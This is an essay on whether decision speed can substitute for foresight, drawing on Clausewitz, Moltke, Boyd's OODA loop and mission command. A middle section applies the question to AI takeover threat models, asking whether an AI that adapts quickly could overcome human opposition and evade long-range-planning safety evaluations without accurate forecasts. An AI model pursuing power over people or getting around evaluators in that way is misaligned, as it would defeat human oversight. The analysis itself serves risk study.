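# Decision Speed versus Foresight in Adversarial Competition

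## Plans, friction and decision cycles

A competitor can gain an advantage through decision speed, by observing a situation, acting on it and seeing the result sooner than its opponent does. It can also gain one through foresight, by forecasting a situation and the results of its own actions far enough ahead to base plans on the forecast. Soldiers have argued since at least the Napoleonic wars about how far to trust a plan, and business strategists and people who study the risks of advanced AI now argue about much the same thing. They disagree about whether a competitor that is fast enough can do without accurate long-range plans.

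Suppose a strong chess player calculates ten moves ahead, while her weak opponent looks only at the current position but makes two moves for each of hers. He can attack a piece with one move and capture it with the next, before she can rescue it. She may well see this coming. If she sees it early enough, she can arrange her pieces so that no double move does much damage, but seeing it only one turn ahead helps her very little. If he gets the extra move only once in twenty turns, she probably wins.

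In *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (2004), Barry Watts, a defence analyst and retired US Air Force officer, applied the same chess comparison to a real campaign. He estimated that by 15 May 1940, five days into the German attack on France and the Low Countries, the Germans were making roughly two moves for every Allied one. But the Allies had also misjudged where the main attack would come. On the morning of 13 May, French commanders still expected it in central Belgium, while German armour was hours away from crossing the Meuse around Sedan. Because the Allies were both slower and wrong about the German plan, the campaign is weaker evidence for the value of speed than the chess game would be.

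### Friction, fog and the reach of a plan

Chess players see the whole board and their pieces go where they put them, but a general can't count on either. In *On War*, unfinished when he died in 1831, the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz used "friction" to mean the accidents, errors and delays that make action in war differ from the plan. Watts traces his first known use of the word to a letter of September 1806, less than three weeks before France defeated Prussia at Jena and Auerstedt. Clausewitz wrote that "Everything in war is very simple, but the simplest thing is difficult" in the book's central passage on friction, which the Dupuy Institute, a military history research group, quotes in Michael Howard and Peter Paret's translation.

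The difficulty comes from small failures adding up. An army is made up of individuals, and even the least important can delay it. If an advance needs ten units to arrive on time, and each has an independent 95% chance of doing so, the chance that all ten will is only about 60%.

Clausewitz was writing against people who thought they could eliminate friction by calculation. Watts describes one such theorist, Dietrich von Bülow, who claimed in 1804 that success depended largely on the angle between two lines drawn from the ends of an army's base to its objective. Bülow held that at 90 degrees or more, victory was about as certain as anyone could reasonably expect. Gerhard von Scharnhorst, who taught Clausewitz in Berlin, thought theory would be more useful if it helped officers cope with surprise and exploit it.

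Watts identifies eight sources of friction in *On War*: danger, physical exertion, imperfect information, resistance inside one's own forces, chance, physical and political limits on the use of force, the unpredictability of dealing with an enemy, and a mismatch between ends and means. Speed affects these sources very unevenly. A side that decides quickly acts on fresher information and can use a lucky accident before it passes. But hurry tires people and leaves less time to catch a garbled order, so it may well add to exertion and internal resistance. Speed doesn't help a government that has chosen the wrong means for its end. *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* (2024), an article in the US Naval War College Review, makes a similar point about new sensors, networks and autonomous systems, which seem to reduce some kinds of friction while amplifying others.

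"Fog of war" usually means uncertainty about the enemy, one's own forces and the ground. Clausewitz supplied the word "fog" but not the phrase. He wrote that three quarters of the factors behind action in war lie in "a fog of greater or lesser uncertainty", again in Howard and Paret's translation. The historian Eugenia Kiesling (2001) argues that he treats problems of information as one part of friction, together with the fear and hardship that hamper a commander. She rejects the split officers often make between fog as a mental problem and friction as a physical one. If she is right, better surveillance can remove only part of friction, because a commander with perfect information still has to move the army.

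Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the Prussian general staff, argued in his essay "On Strategy" (1871) that no plan of operations can reach "with any certainty beyond the first contact with the main hostile force". He reasoned that victory or defeat in the first battle changes the situation so much that nobody can foresee what will follow, so commanders have to make new strategic decisions based on the result. The quotation archive WIST excerpts the essay in Daniel Hughes and Harry Bell's translation.

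Moltke wrote that no plan extends with certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. The popular version, that no plan survives contact with the enemy, drops both qualifications. He planned in detail up to that encounter. In *War Plans*, the historian Michael Howard describes Moltke's thinking in 1858 about a French invasion of Germany. Moltke had worked out that Prussia would need 33 days to mobilise a force able to resist, and that it would have to abandon the left bank of the Rhine. A quicker decision on the day of the invasion could have saved some hours, but saving weeks would have required preparation years earlier, based on a forecast.

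### Tempo and the three levels of war

A decision cycle is one full pass from observing a situation to acting on it and seeing the result. The best-known model is the OODA loop of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. A cycle's length matters relative to the opponent's, so an army that cuts its cycle from four days to two gains no advantage over an opponent that has done the same. Military doctrine therefore uses the concept of tempo. Alastair Luft's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (2023) gives NATO's definition as "the rate of military action relative to the enemy". The US Army's definition, as The Company Leader's *understanding the tempo of reconnaissance* (2019) reports it, also measures operations relative to the enemy and includes rhythm as well as speed.

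Luft, a Canadian lieutenant-colonel, splits tempo into speed and timing, and takes his example from boxing. Between a jab and the cross that follows it, a boxer is briefly between actions and easy to disrupt. An opponent who hits in that moment gains more than one who merely throws punches faster. Luft also points to the Schlieffen Plan, Germany's design for a rapid victory over France in 1914, which relied on speed and failed for lack of flexibility. But marching fast along a fixed plan differs from having a short decision cycle, and the Schlieffen Plan was a long-range forecast that an army executed in a hurry. Its failure is evidence that speed of movement is no substitute for the ability to change course.

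Military writers distinguish three levels of war, and plans, friction and decision cycles can occur at each. The tactical level is the single fight. The operational level is the campaign, in which commanders arrange fights and movements over days or weeks. At the strategic level, governments and high commands choose which campaigns to wage, and with what means, for a political end.

Speed helps most reliably in single combat. A pilot sees the result of a turn within seconds and can correct it, and one person carries out the whole decision cycle. According to an article in the defence publication War on the Rocks, the cycle becomes a network of many linked loops as it scales up, and these loops depend on communication between people. Each added link is another point where fog and friction can arise. Even if a headquarters thinks twice as fast, it may spend most of its cycle waiting for reports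 and for units to move.

*Speed of Relevance and Tempo in Multi-Domain Operations* (2026), from NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence (C2COE), reports that AI-supported targeting now runs in near real time at the tactical level. It argues that compressing the decision itself "changes nothing" at the operational level, where the quality and timing of a headquarters' assessments matter instead.

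This would be too strong as a claim about operational speed in general. Watts compares 1940 with the ground offensive of 24–28 February 1991 against Iraq, in which he thinks coalition forces made two moves, possibly more, for each Iraqi one. The Iraqis never recovered from this corps-level advantage. But the coalition took its most important step before the ground offensive began. During 39 days of air attack, it moved two corps hundreds of miles west, apparently without the Iraqis noticing. This slow, deliberate work depended on forecasting where the Iraqi army would be looking. Deciding on it a few hours sooner would have made little difference, and to that extent C2COE has a point. Like 1940, 1991 is also a poor test of speed alone, because the faster side had the better plan as well.

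The case for speed is even weaker at the strategic level. Elements of Iraq's Republican Guard escaped in 1991, much as some 338,000 Allied troops escaped from Dunkirk in 1940, and Watts attributes both escapes to friction at the operational and strategic levels on the winning side. Some wars depend on how long each side will keep bearing its losses, and a faster battalion has little influence on that. Ho Chi Minh, for example, calculated in the 1940s that he could beat the French even if he lost ten soldiers for every French soldier killed.

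### Predicting, reacting and forcing a reaction

A competitor can use foresight to predict an opponent's move and prepare for it. This is the only way to use preparations that take months, but it fails when the prediction is wrong. Watts summarizes the standard study of such a failure, Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor. American cryptanalysts had broken Japan's top diplomatic code, and naval intelligence was following the patterns of Japanese military radio traffic. But the Americans didn't know the date or the targets, and they had no sound estimate of how much risk Japan would accept. The useful signals were buried among many irrelevant ones, and earlier false alarms had made people less attentive. Wohlstetter thought the problem of surprise was fundamentally insoluble because people pay attention to what they already expect.

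A competitor can instead wait for the opponent to move and respond before the move has had its full effect. This requires no forecast of the opponent's choice, but the defender must understand what has just happened. In December 1941, news of Pearl Harbor reached Manila nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft struck there. The American commanders had time to act but used it poorly. They correctly reasoned that Japan's large carriers were busy elsewhere, but they wrongly believed that the Japanese Zero fighter could not reach the Philippines from Formosa. Deciding faster would not have corrected that mistake.

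The remaining way is to force the opponent to react by making threats too serious to ignore. For example, a check in chess leaves the other player only a few legal replies, so the attacker needs to look ahead along only a few lines. Watts similarly suggests tracking the set of viable options open to each side in war. In 1940 and 1991, the losing side's set shrank within days, until its best remaining option was to save what troops and equipment it could. Forcing a reaction thus makes the opponent easier to predict, because it has fewer options.

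Forcing a reaction still requires some forecasting, however. The attacker has to judge correctly that the threat demands an answer and which answers exist. Luft's other example against speed is General MacArthur's rush into North Korea in 1950. The advance forced a reaction, but it did so by drawing a new opponent, China, into the war, and it led to several defeats in November and December.

### Why writers on AI risk ask the question

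In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what abilities an AI system would need to gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his argument, quotes his threshold for this as a technological advantage sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom lists six such abilities, which he calls cognitive superpowers. One is "strategizing", which *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, explains as "achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition". *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) paraphrases it as strategic planning, forecasting and analysis.

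Reaching a distant goal and overcoming opposition are different tasks, though the same term is used for both. Reaching a distant goal seems to require foresight almost by definition, but overcoming opposition may not if the system can observe its opponents' actions and respond before they are complete. An AI that adapted fast enough might get past its opponents one step at a time without ever accurately predicting the contest's course.

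Other writers on the subject mostly include some prediction in their accounts. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) lists "strategic awareness" among the conditions for a dangerous system, meaning that its plans rest on a reasonably accurate model of what gaining power over people would bring about. This is a modest requirement, since a system could know that controlling a data centre makes it harder to switch off and still be unable to predict what a parliament will do next year. The forum post *Not all capabilities will be created equal* requires more: modelling and predicting people and groups, planning robustly on the scale of years, and adjusting plans fluidly as situations change. It counts foresight and adaptation together as strategic capacity, and leaves unclear how much of one could make up for a shortage of the other.

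If lasting control requires forecasts over years, an AI that forecasts badly is less dangerous than its other skills suggest, and the known limits on prediction offer some protection. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* acknowledges that those limits are real but says AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. If quick adaptation is enough, even firm limits on prediction offer no protection, and evaluators who rely on a test of long-range planning could judge a system safe when it is dangerous for other reasons. Watts's list of frictions gives a rough idea of what would hinder such a system against slow human institutions. Software would avoid danger and physical exertion, at least in Clausewitz's sense, but would still face imperfect information, chance and an opponent with a will of its own.

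*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, treats the level of intelligence needed for a decisive strategic advantage as an open question. In one route it raises, AI systems that could replace human workers might give their developer a large economic lead over other actors without any further rise in capability, and the developer might then convert that lead into stable control. Building the lead requires a great deal of ordinary work, where speed plainly helps, but converting it into control would presumably still require a human or machine to have a plan.

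## Boyd's OODA loop

John Boyd flew fighters at the very end of the Korean War, taught air combat for six years at Nellis Air Force Base, and retired from the US Air Force as a colonel in 1975. He spent the next two decades turning what he had learned into a general theory of conflict. People usually cite him for the claim that the side with the shorter decision cycle wins, but his eventual argument was more complicated.

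### From Korea to the 1995 diagram

Boyd started from the puzzle of why the American F-86 did much better in combat than the Soviet-built MiG-15, which was more manoeuvrable according to calculations. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), gives the usual figure of ten MiGs shot down for each American loss. Historians dispute that ratio, partly because an air force can count its own losses more reliably than its pilots' kills.

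Brown and Osinga explain in *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (2025) that Boyd attributed the American success to good training, a cockpit with a clear all-round view, and "fast transients", meaning quick changes from one manoeuvre to another. The F-86 also had powered controls, so its pilots could fly closer to their aircraft's limits than MiG pilots could.

Even an undisputed ratio would not show how much each of these factors contributed. Hammond adds that the ratio fell to about one to one in Vietnam, where the Americans had newer aircraft and unreliable missiles. *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025) reports that the US Navy's results improved dramatically after it set up its Top Gun school in 1969. That suggests training also contributed a good deal in Korea, and training improves a pilot's understanding of what he sees as well as his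 reaction time.

In a short essay, "Destruction and Creation" (1976), Boyd argued that people understand and cope with the world through mental models, which they have to keep taking apart and rebuilding as the world changes. His favourite example was the snowmobile, which combines parts of earlier machines. Boyd also claimed that a person or organisation that checks a model only against itself will drift further from reality. He supported this with Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, and with the second law of thermodynamics.

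Critics have called this pseudoscience, and they have a point, since a theorem about formal proofs can't establish whether a general staff has misread its enemy. But the practical conclusion doesn't depend on the theorem, because a headquarters that never checks its map against reports from the ground will eventually have an inaccurate map.

The essay doesn't mention OODA loops. A reader who retyped it notes this in a comment on *Bookends* (2016), a post on the blog Slightly East of New, and adds that in a 1977 interview Boyd spoke only of observing, deciding and acting. If that is right, Boyd added orientation, the step he came to think mattered most, over the next few years. But Chet Richards, an associate of Boyd's who writes the blog, dates the phrase "operating inside the OODA loop" to the mid-1970s, so the exact chronology is unclear.

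"Patterns of Conflict", a briefing that Boyd began in 1977 and expanded to 193 slides, applied the idea to war in general. Its opening slides recommend operating at a faster tempo than the adversary or, "better yet", getting inside the adversary's cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action. Boyd's three examples were the F-86 against the MiG-15, the German attack on France in 1940 and an Israeli raid in 1976. He wanted a commander to compress his own side's time and stretch out the enemy's. The enemy would then face activity that seemed threatening and ambiguous, and would overreact to some of it and underreact to the rest.

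Boyd didn't draw the loop until 1995. In Slightly East of New's *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025), Richards recalls receiving a pencil draft in the post early that year, with a note asking him to turn it into a computer graphic. He and Boyd argued mostly about the arrows inside the orientation box. As late as 1989, Boyd was still describing the loop as a simple sequence of four steps, according to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*. The people who learned it that way had therefore learned it from him, although his defenders often complain that this is a misreading.

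### The four steps and the paths between them

Air University accidentally cut off part of the final diagram when it published Boyd's slides. The corrected version, in the university's *Errata*, has four boxes.

In observation, a competitor takes in unfolding circumstances, outside information and the results of their own earlier actions. In orientation, they interpret all this through inherited traits, culture, previous experience and new information, taking ideas apart and rebuilding them as Boyd had described in 1976. Boyd labelled decision a "hypothesis" because the competitor is guessing that an action will have a certain effect, and action a "test" because it shows whether the guess was right.

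In Boyd's diagram, arrows marked "feed forward" lead from observation to orientation, then to decision and action. Feedback arrows return from decision and action to observation, so a pilot who has begun a turn watches its effect. Two more arrows, both marked "implicit guidance and control", lead from orientation. One returns to observation, and the other bypasses decision to reach action.

The arrow to action represents what experts do. A practised pilot who notices an enemy sliding in behind him breaks into a hard turn without comparing options. He compared them in training, perhaps years earlier, so he saves time by skipping the comparison rather than rushing it. Boyd thought organisations could do something similar. *A Critique of The Boyd Theory* (Polk, 1999), a US Army monograph, describes Boyd's view that people who share an outlook can coordinate with few explicit orders.

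Orientation also guides observation, because people look where they expect something to happen. Wohlstetter used the same habit to explain the surprise at Pearl Harbor. A mistaken orientation can therefore keep people from seeing the evidence that would correct it. Skipping the decision step speeds up action whether the judgement behind it is good or bad, and it removes a chance to question that judgement.

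### Two cycles to one

Suppose an attacking column can cross a river by a north bridge or a south bridge. The attacker needs six hours to observe, decide, move and see the result. The defender has one reserve force and needs twelve hours for the same steps.

| Hour | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Heads for the north bridge | Sees this and orders the reserve north |
| 6 | Sees the reserve leave and turns south | Reserve is still marching north |
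| 12 | Crosses the south bridge | Reserve reaches the north bridge; headquarters learns of the crossing and orders it south |
| 18 | Sees the reserve coming and turns towards a rail junction | Reserve is still marching south |
| 24 | Captures the junction | Reserve reaches the south bridge |

Each of the defender's orders was sensible when headquarters gave it, but by the time the reserve arrived, the attacker had seen it coming and gone elsewhere. The attacker had to forecast only a few hours ahead, to judge that a force marching north could not turn round in time, and did not need to forecast the whole campaign.

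In this example, the defender's delay stays the same. At hour 12 and again at hour 24, the reserve arrives where the attacker was heading twelve hours earlier. By contrast, Polk quotes a summary of Boyd's theory in which the slower side "falls farther and farther behind", with each action later than the one before.

The delay would grow if the defender dealt with every development in turn. The attacker produces a new one every 6 hours and the defender takes 12 hours to handle each, so the first response would come 12 hours after the development it addresses, the second 18 and the third 24. If the defender discarded older reports and always started from the latest, the delay would stay at 12 hours.

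Losses can also lengthen the slower side's cycle. If capturing the junction cuts the defender's fuel supply, the defender might need fifteen hours for its next move. Or the defender may start responding badly because it is responding late. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decisions under pressure, compared this to "pilot-induced oscillation", in which a pilot corrects too late and too hard and so makes the aircraft's swings worse. Boyd mainly hoped that the enemy's judgement would collapse, with staff no longer trusting their reports or fitting each new one into a picture that was already wrong.

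None of this follows from the two-to-one ratio alone. The attacker's moves must do enough damage that the defender can't ignore them, and the attacker must be able to keep making them without exhausting its troops or losing control of them. The moves must also be hard to anticipate. If the attacker alternates between north and south, the defender can learn the pattern and send the reserve to the correct bridge first, in which case a little foresight cancels the whole advantage in speed. Finally, the defender must have no safe option that works whatever the attacker does, and in this example it does have one, since it could blow up both bridges.

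### The faster loop or the better orientation

The simple reading of Boyd became official American policy. *Joint Vision 2010*, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 1996, promised that US forces would gain "OODA-loop dominance" by going through the four steps much faster than their opponents. Brown and Osinga think this misses Boyd's main theme, which is how people and organisations adapt. On their fuller reading, the advantage goes to the side that understands the situation better and can disrupt the other side's understanding.

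Under the simple reading, a side that decides quickly but wrongly should still beat a slower opponent, whereas under the fuller one it will probably make its mistakes sooner, and a clever enemy can feed it false signals that it will act on promptly. Raska similarly worries that in AI-assisted command, software trained on past data may take over orientation as well as speed up the cycle.

They also differ on whether to decide slowly. A carmaker can shorten the total time it takes to design a car by delaying decisions until it is sure it won't have to revisit them, which a simple reading of Boyd would count as a loss of tempo. Hammond says that "rapidity" for Boyd included knowing when to slow down, and that Boyd always listed it with variety, harmony and initiative. Polk, who served in Bosnia, found that speed contributed less there than it would in battle, but that staying a step ahead of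 the other parties was still critical.

Disrupting an opponent's orientation takes some foresight. Boyd wanted to know what an adversary valued and feared and how the adversary had acted in the past, and Hammond reports that Boyd came to think anthropology more important for this than military intelligence. Such knowledge is useful mainly for predicting how someone will react. Boyd distrusted long, detailed plans, but he relied on a model of the opponent that would hold for at least the next few moves, so his work gives little support to the view that speed makes prediction unnecessary.

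The fuller reading is more plausible than the simple one but much harder to test. To test the simple one, an observer can time two headquarters before a battle and predict that the quicker one will win. Nobody has a comparable measure of orientation, so it is tempting to infer after the battle that the winner had better orientation. Boyd never stated the theory as a falsifiable hypothesis.

### Objections and replies

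Despite his monograph's title, Polk mostly defends Boyd, but he also collects objections from fellow army officers. Robert Bateman argued that a fighter pilot sees his opponent directly, whereas a general works from partial and faulty reports. A general must also act through subordinates, who start their own decision cycles when they receive his orders. Polk replies that the friction of ground combat creates more chances to exploit a slow enemy. Boyd had also accounted for levels of command, arguing that higher levels must work at a slower rhythm because they have more events to consider, while lower levels exploit a faster rhythm within it.

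Major J. P. Storr went further and denied that OODA loops exist at all, because a real army has many decision processes running at once at different levels. He also thought it unsafe to generalise from aircraft to the command of large formations. Brown and Osinga answer that critics like him have mostly attacked the simple circle, which Boyd never drew. That answers the complaint about the diagram, and it is sensible to describe an army as having rhythms within rhythms. But with many rhythms at once, the meaning of "two cycles to one" is much less clear. An army could be faster than its enemy in every battalion and slower in every corps, and the theory doesn't specify which matters more.

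Huba Wass de Czege, an army colonel who helped write the army's main operations manual, doubted that modern armies are as fragile as Boyd's followers assumed. He noted that the Soviet army did not collapse when Germany invaded in 1941. He added that deception only works on an enemy sophisticated enough to notice a false signal but not to see through it, and that at some point numbers matter. William Lind, a congressional adviser who turned Boyd's ideas into a handbook for the Marine Corps, replied that an outnumbered army is bound to lose a contest of attrition, so it should try something else. Lind's argument is a good reason to try Boyd's methods, but it doesn't show that they work.

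Evidence of that kind would be very valuable, but the example Polk mentions is weak. Klein told him of Soviet studies that reportedly found that units able to halve their decision time could consistently beat opponents five times as large. Klein himself treated the finding as unverified, and it had been passed along several times before Polk reported it.

Most of Boyd's own evidence is historical. He worked from secondary sources, and even defenders such as Brown and Osinga acknowledge that he used or "cherry-picked" history to support patterns he had first noticed in air combat. He read heavily about German commanders of the Second World War and sat in on interviews with some of them, but defeated generals have an interest in praising their own methods. Daniel Bolger, another of the officers in Polk's monograph, argued that the celebrated German and Israeli victories owed more to weak opponents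 than to superior ideas.

Stephen Robinson, the most hostile of the critics, calls Boyd a "blind strategist" who fraudulently misread history, and blames manoeuvre warfare for disastrous decisions in Iraq and Afghanistan. Greenwood and Hoffman, in *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, call this attack facile and hyperbolic, though they accept that Boyd was no professional historian and chose his cases with some bias. Blaming Boyd's briefings for the Iraq war does seem a stretch, but the bias alone would weaken his argument. If he chose cases because they fitted it, the number that fit doesn't show how often the faster side wins.

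Brown and Osinga offer one good defence of Boyd's method. He studied the countermove to each style of war he admired, and he looked at cases in which blitzkrieg and guerrilla warfare failed. Someone seeking only confirmation would have left those out. His slides are therefore better as a catalogue of ways speed can help or fail than as proof of a general law.

Cavanaugh (2021), in *The Weakness of OODA*, accepts that the loop is useful in tactics but objects to its use in strategy, since an army can win most of its battles and still lose the war. He points out that autocracies such as North Korea can act without first persuading a legislature or the public, but North Korea doesn't get whatever it wants. A fast winner may also provoke new enemies, as Napoleon did when his victories led other countries to ally against France. Cavanaugh also thinks Boyd's followers have no right to complain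 that everyone misunderstands Boyd, because he left almost nothing in writing.

The North Korean example is weaker than it looks. A government that can launch an attack at will can move quickly from decision to action, but its full cycle could still be quite long if it is slow to learn what the attack achieved or punishes officials who report bad news. The point about Napoleon is harder to answer, because each of his victories changed who was in the contest. A commander who looks only at his current opponent won't foresee such changes, however quickly he completes the loop.

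Greenwood and Hoffman, retired Marine officers and self-described admirers of Boyd, defend him on the ground that he cared about relative tempo rather than haste. But at the strategic level they propose replacing the loop with their own model, whose steps are discovery, design, decision, and dissemination and monitoring. They write that strategy is "less about making fast decisions" and more about finding the right problem and a sound solution. They add an explicit assessment of risk, which they think Boyd neglected, and tell planners to keep checking old assumptions against events. Their example of patient work is War Plan Orange, the American plan for defeating Japan, which planners developed over 35 years. They thus concede most of what Cavanaugh was asking for on the value of speed in strategy.

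### A dogfight and a war economy

The value of a shorter cycle depends heavily on the contest. The advantage compounds only if a competitor can act at least about as fast as its opponent can reorient. Its actions need large and immediate effects, since otherwise the opponent can safely ignore them. They should also take few resources and be easy to reverse, so that a wrong guess does little harm. The competitor also needs a decent model of how the contest works, because someone who can't predict even the direct result of an action gains nothing by acting sooner.

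There must also be few competitors. In a market with thousands of traders, a firm that reacts first to news earns a steady profit, but it doesn't make its rivals progressively more confused, because they are responding to the market as a whole and not to that firm.

A dogfight between two aircraft meets nearly all these conditions. A pilot can reverse a turn within seconds, and the opponent has to respond or risk being shot down. Both pilots know how aircraft behave. As an instructor at Nellis, Boyd had a standing $40 bet that he could start with any pilot behind him and get into position for a kill within 40 seconds. According to Hammond, he never lost it, although that record reflects skill as much as speed.

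Even in a dogfight, each maneuver uses up energy. A hard turn reduces speed, and a pilot who makes too many ends up slow and low, with no energy left to maneuver. This is why Boyd wanted a fighter that could both lose and regain energy faster than its opponent. With a dozen aircraft in the same area, the condition that there are few competitors also begins to fail.

A war economy fails most of the conditions. Suppose a ministry takes four weeks to approve a tank factory and builders take two years to finish it. If the ministry halves its decision time, the first tank appears two weeks earlier, which shortens the 108-week process by about 2%. The enemy will probably notice the building site within months and then have well over a year to adjust. The ministry can't cheaply turn a half-built tank factory into a shipyard, and many firms, allies and suppliers affect what it eventually produces.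 Its success depends much more on whether it correctly forecast, two years ahead, that the army would need tanks than on how quickly it approved the factory.

Some parts of a war economy resemble a dogfight. Once a drone factory is running, its engineers may be able to change the design every few weeks. That would be far too slow for a pilot, but if the enemy needs months to adapt its defences, the engineers are inside its decision cycle. They can do this only because someone decided to build the factory long before anyone knew which designs it would have to make.

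## Mission command: delegating decisions to act sooner

The defender in the example of the two bridges needed twelve hours to answer each move. An army can often shorten such a cycle by letting the officer nearest the bridge decide, even if no one thinks or marches faster. Soldiers call this mission command. Superiors set the purpose and subordinates choose the means. The German term is *Auftragstaktik*, literally "mission tactics".

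### What goes into the order

Suppose a brigade commander wants to capture a town. Under detailed command, she tells a battalion which hill to occupy, by what route and at what hour. Under mission command, she tells the battalion's commander to keep enemy reinforcements out of the town until Thursday (the purpose) by blocking the northern road (the task). She gives him engineers and six hours of artillery support (the resources), and forbids him to cross the river, because another brigade is shelling the far bank (a limit). He works out the rest. If the reinforcements come by the western road, he should block that road instead, because blocking the northern one no longer serves the purpose.

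The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) calls the statement of purpose the "commander's intent". Commanders should write it themselves, in a brief paragraph clear enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. Before departing from an order, a subordinate should ask whether doing so would further the intent, and whether the gain outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation. Subordinates who have time tell their superior first. If they can't reach the superior, or the opportunity would pass while they waited, they must depart from the order. If unsure whether to ask or act, they should act. The superior stays responsible for the result.

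The manual's best example is a letter of April 1864 from Ulysses Grant, who commanded the Union armies in the American Civil War, to William Sherman. Grant asked Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources. He left the method to Sherman, but asked to see his plan as early as possible. In his reply six days later, Sherman promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general. Grant's letter had not spelled that out, but Sherman inferred it from the overall plan, so the two armies worked together better than the order alone required.

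### Where the time goes

Suppose a company finds an unguarded river crossing. Its report goes up through battalion and brigade to division, and the decision comes back the same way. At two hours a step, the six steps take twelve hours, whereas the company commander could have decided in one. If the crossing takes five hours, delegation cuts the whole cycle from seventeen hours to six, so the company can act nearly three times as often. If the movement takes two days, the cycle falls only from sixty hours to forty-nine. Delegation therefore helps most when the action itself is quick.

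Referring every decision upwards also creates a queue when requests reach a headquarters faster than it can handle them, as could happen to the defender at the bridges. Moltke warned that a commander who keeps intervening takes on more tasks than he can carry out, and thought the advantage of intervening "largely illusory".

Delegation also reduces how much a superior has to predict. Under the American field regulations of 1905, quoted in the U.S. Army manual, officers were to avoid detailed instructions when an order would take a long time to arrive or when they couldn't completely forecast the circumstances in which it would be carried out. The brigade commander doesn't need to know which road the reinforcements will take, but she must be right that keeping them out will let her capture the town. If she is wrong, a quick and inventive battalion won't save the plan. Under the manual, senior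 commanders are expected to use the time they save to prepare for what might follow the current fight, so delegation shifts some of their foresight from the details of this operation to the next one.

### From Prussia to the American, British and Israeli armies

After Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, reformers including Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, made delegation a normal way to run large armies, and Prussia practised it in the wars of 1864, 1866 and 1870. The German army wrote delegation into its regulations in 1888.

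*Mission Command During the War of Movement in World War I* (Sonnenberger, 2014) describes how the German armies used mission command against France in 1870. They advanced towards where they thought the enemy was. Whichever unit met the French first held them in place from the front, while neighbouring units marched towards the sound of the guns and attacked from the side. These units needed few messages because they could follow the noise.

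*The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik*, an essay on German command in 1914, argues that Moltke commanded loosely largely because his communications could carry only short directives. If so, delegation was partly a workaround, and an army with good radios needs another reason to keep it. One reason is that requests still queue at headquarters, since a radio delivers them faster but doesn't help a general think about them.

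The American, British and Israeli armies adopted mission command in earnest from the 1980s. Shamir's *Transforming Command* (2011) compares them and finds that they used it with mixed success. Shamir describes mission command as a contract in which the commander trusts the subordinate to act sensibly without supervision. He traces American command traditions to corporate management and Israeli ones to necessity, and thinks the British were caught between extremes. He calls the difference between doctrine and behaviour the "praxis gap". According to The Army Leader's *Adopting Mission Command*, he also blames a "cognitive gap", meaning that armies often misunderstood what they were adopting.

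The US Army ran into both problems. In 2012 it replaced the term "command and control" with "mission command" in its doctrine, so the new term meant both a philosophy of delegation and routine headquarters functions. It later reversed the change. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend, then head of its training and doctrine command, admitted that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". Senior leaders said that mandatory training had left junior leaders too little room to lead. A captain who expects punishment for an honest mistake will ask permission whatever the manual says, which adds the twelve hours back to the decision.

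### Adapting locally and fitting together

On the night of 9 July 1943, high winds scattered American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever they found, cutting communication lines and setting up roadblocks, and the most exaggerated German reports put their number at ten times the true figure. The army's manual attributes much of the operation's success to their initiative. A manual that encourages initiative will naturally include an example in which it worked, but these groups also had an unusually easy task, because a few men can cut a telephone line without knowing what the next group is doing. The manual recommends tighter control for a river crossing or the landing phase of an air assault, where several units must act together in a short time.

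Dessein and Santos (2006), in *Adaptive Organizations*, put this trade-off into a model. An organisation has n tasks and gives t of them to each worker. Each worker sees local conditions that the others don't, and would like to adjust to them. But the other tasks have to fit whatever the worker does, and colleagues understand a message about it only with probability p. When the message fails, they prepare for the action they would normally expect. The further the worker departs from that action, the worse the misfit. The best policy is to adjust by only a fraction of what local conditions call for:

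fraction = φ / (φ + β(n − t)(1 − p))

Here φ is the importance of suiting local conditions and β is the importance of fitting together. The results below are for ten tasks.

| Situation | How far each worker should adjust |
|---|---|
| One task each, both aims matter equally, no messages get through | 10% |
| The same, but nine messages in ten get through | 53% |
| No messages get through, but fit matters a tenth as much | 53% |
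| One worker does all ten tasks | 100% |

The paratroopers were close to the third row, and a river crossing without radios is close to the first. The model also helps explain why better communication need not lead to central control. When colleagues learn of a change in time to adjust, each can safely change more. American special operations forces in Iraq later relied on similar logic. Dessein and Santos find that halfway arrangements often do worse than either extreme, so an organisation should tend to have either strict scripts and narrow jobs or broad jobs with much freedom and communication. They borrow an example from Kodak, where groups designing parts of the same camera made improvements without telling one another, and the parts didn't fit.

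These workers all want what is best for the organisation, but most generals also have interests of their own. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) drops the assumption of shared goals. In its model, two division managers each know their own local conditions and care more about their own division than the other. Either they talk and then decide separately, or they report to an impartial headquarters that decides for both. Nobody can verify what the managers say, so they exaggerate.

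If managers care only about their own divisions, and coordination matters as much as adapting to local conditions, each manager wants headquarters to believe that his conditions are 1.5 times as extreme as they are. If coordination matters four times as much, this rises to 1.8, because he expects headquarters to impose more of a compromise. When he talks to the other manager instead, the same increase in the importance of coordination lowers the figure from 3 to 2.25, because both managers have more reason to listen to each other. Headquarters still gets more accurate information than the managers get from each other, but the difference shrinks as coordination becomes more important.

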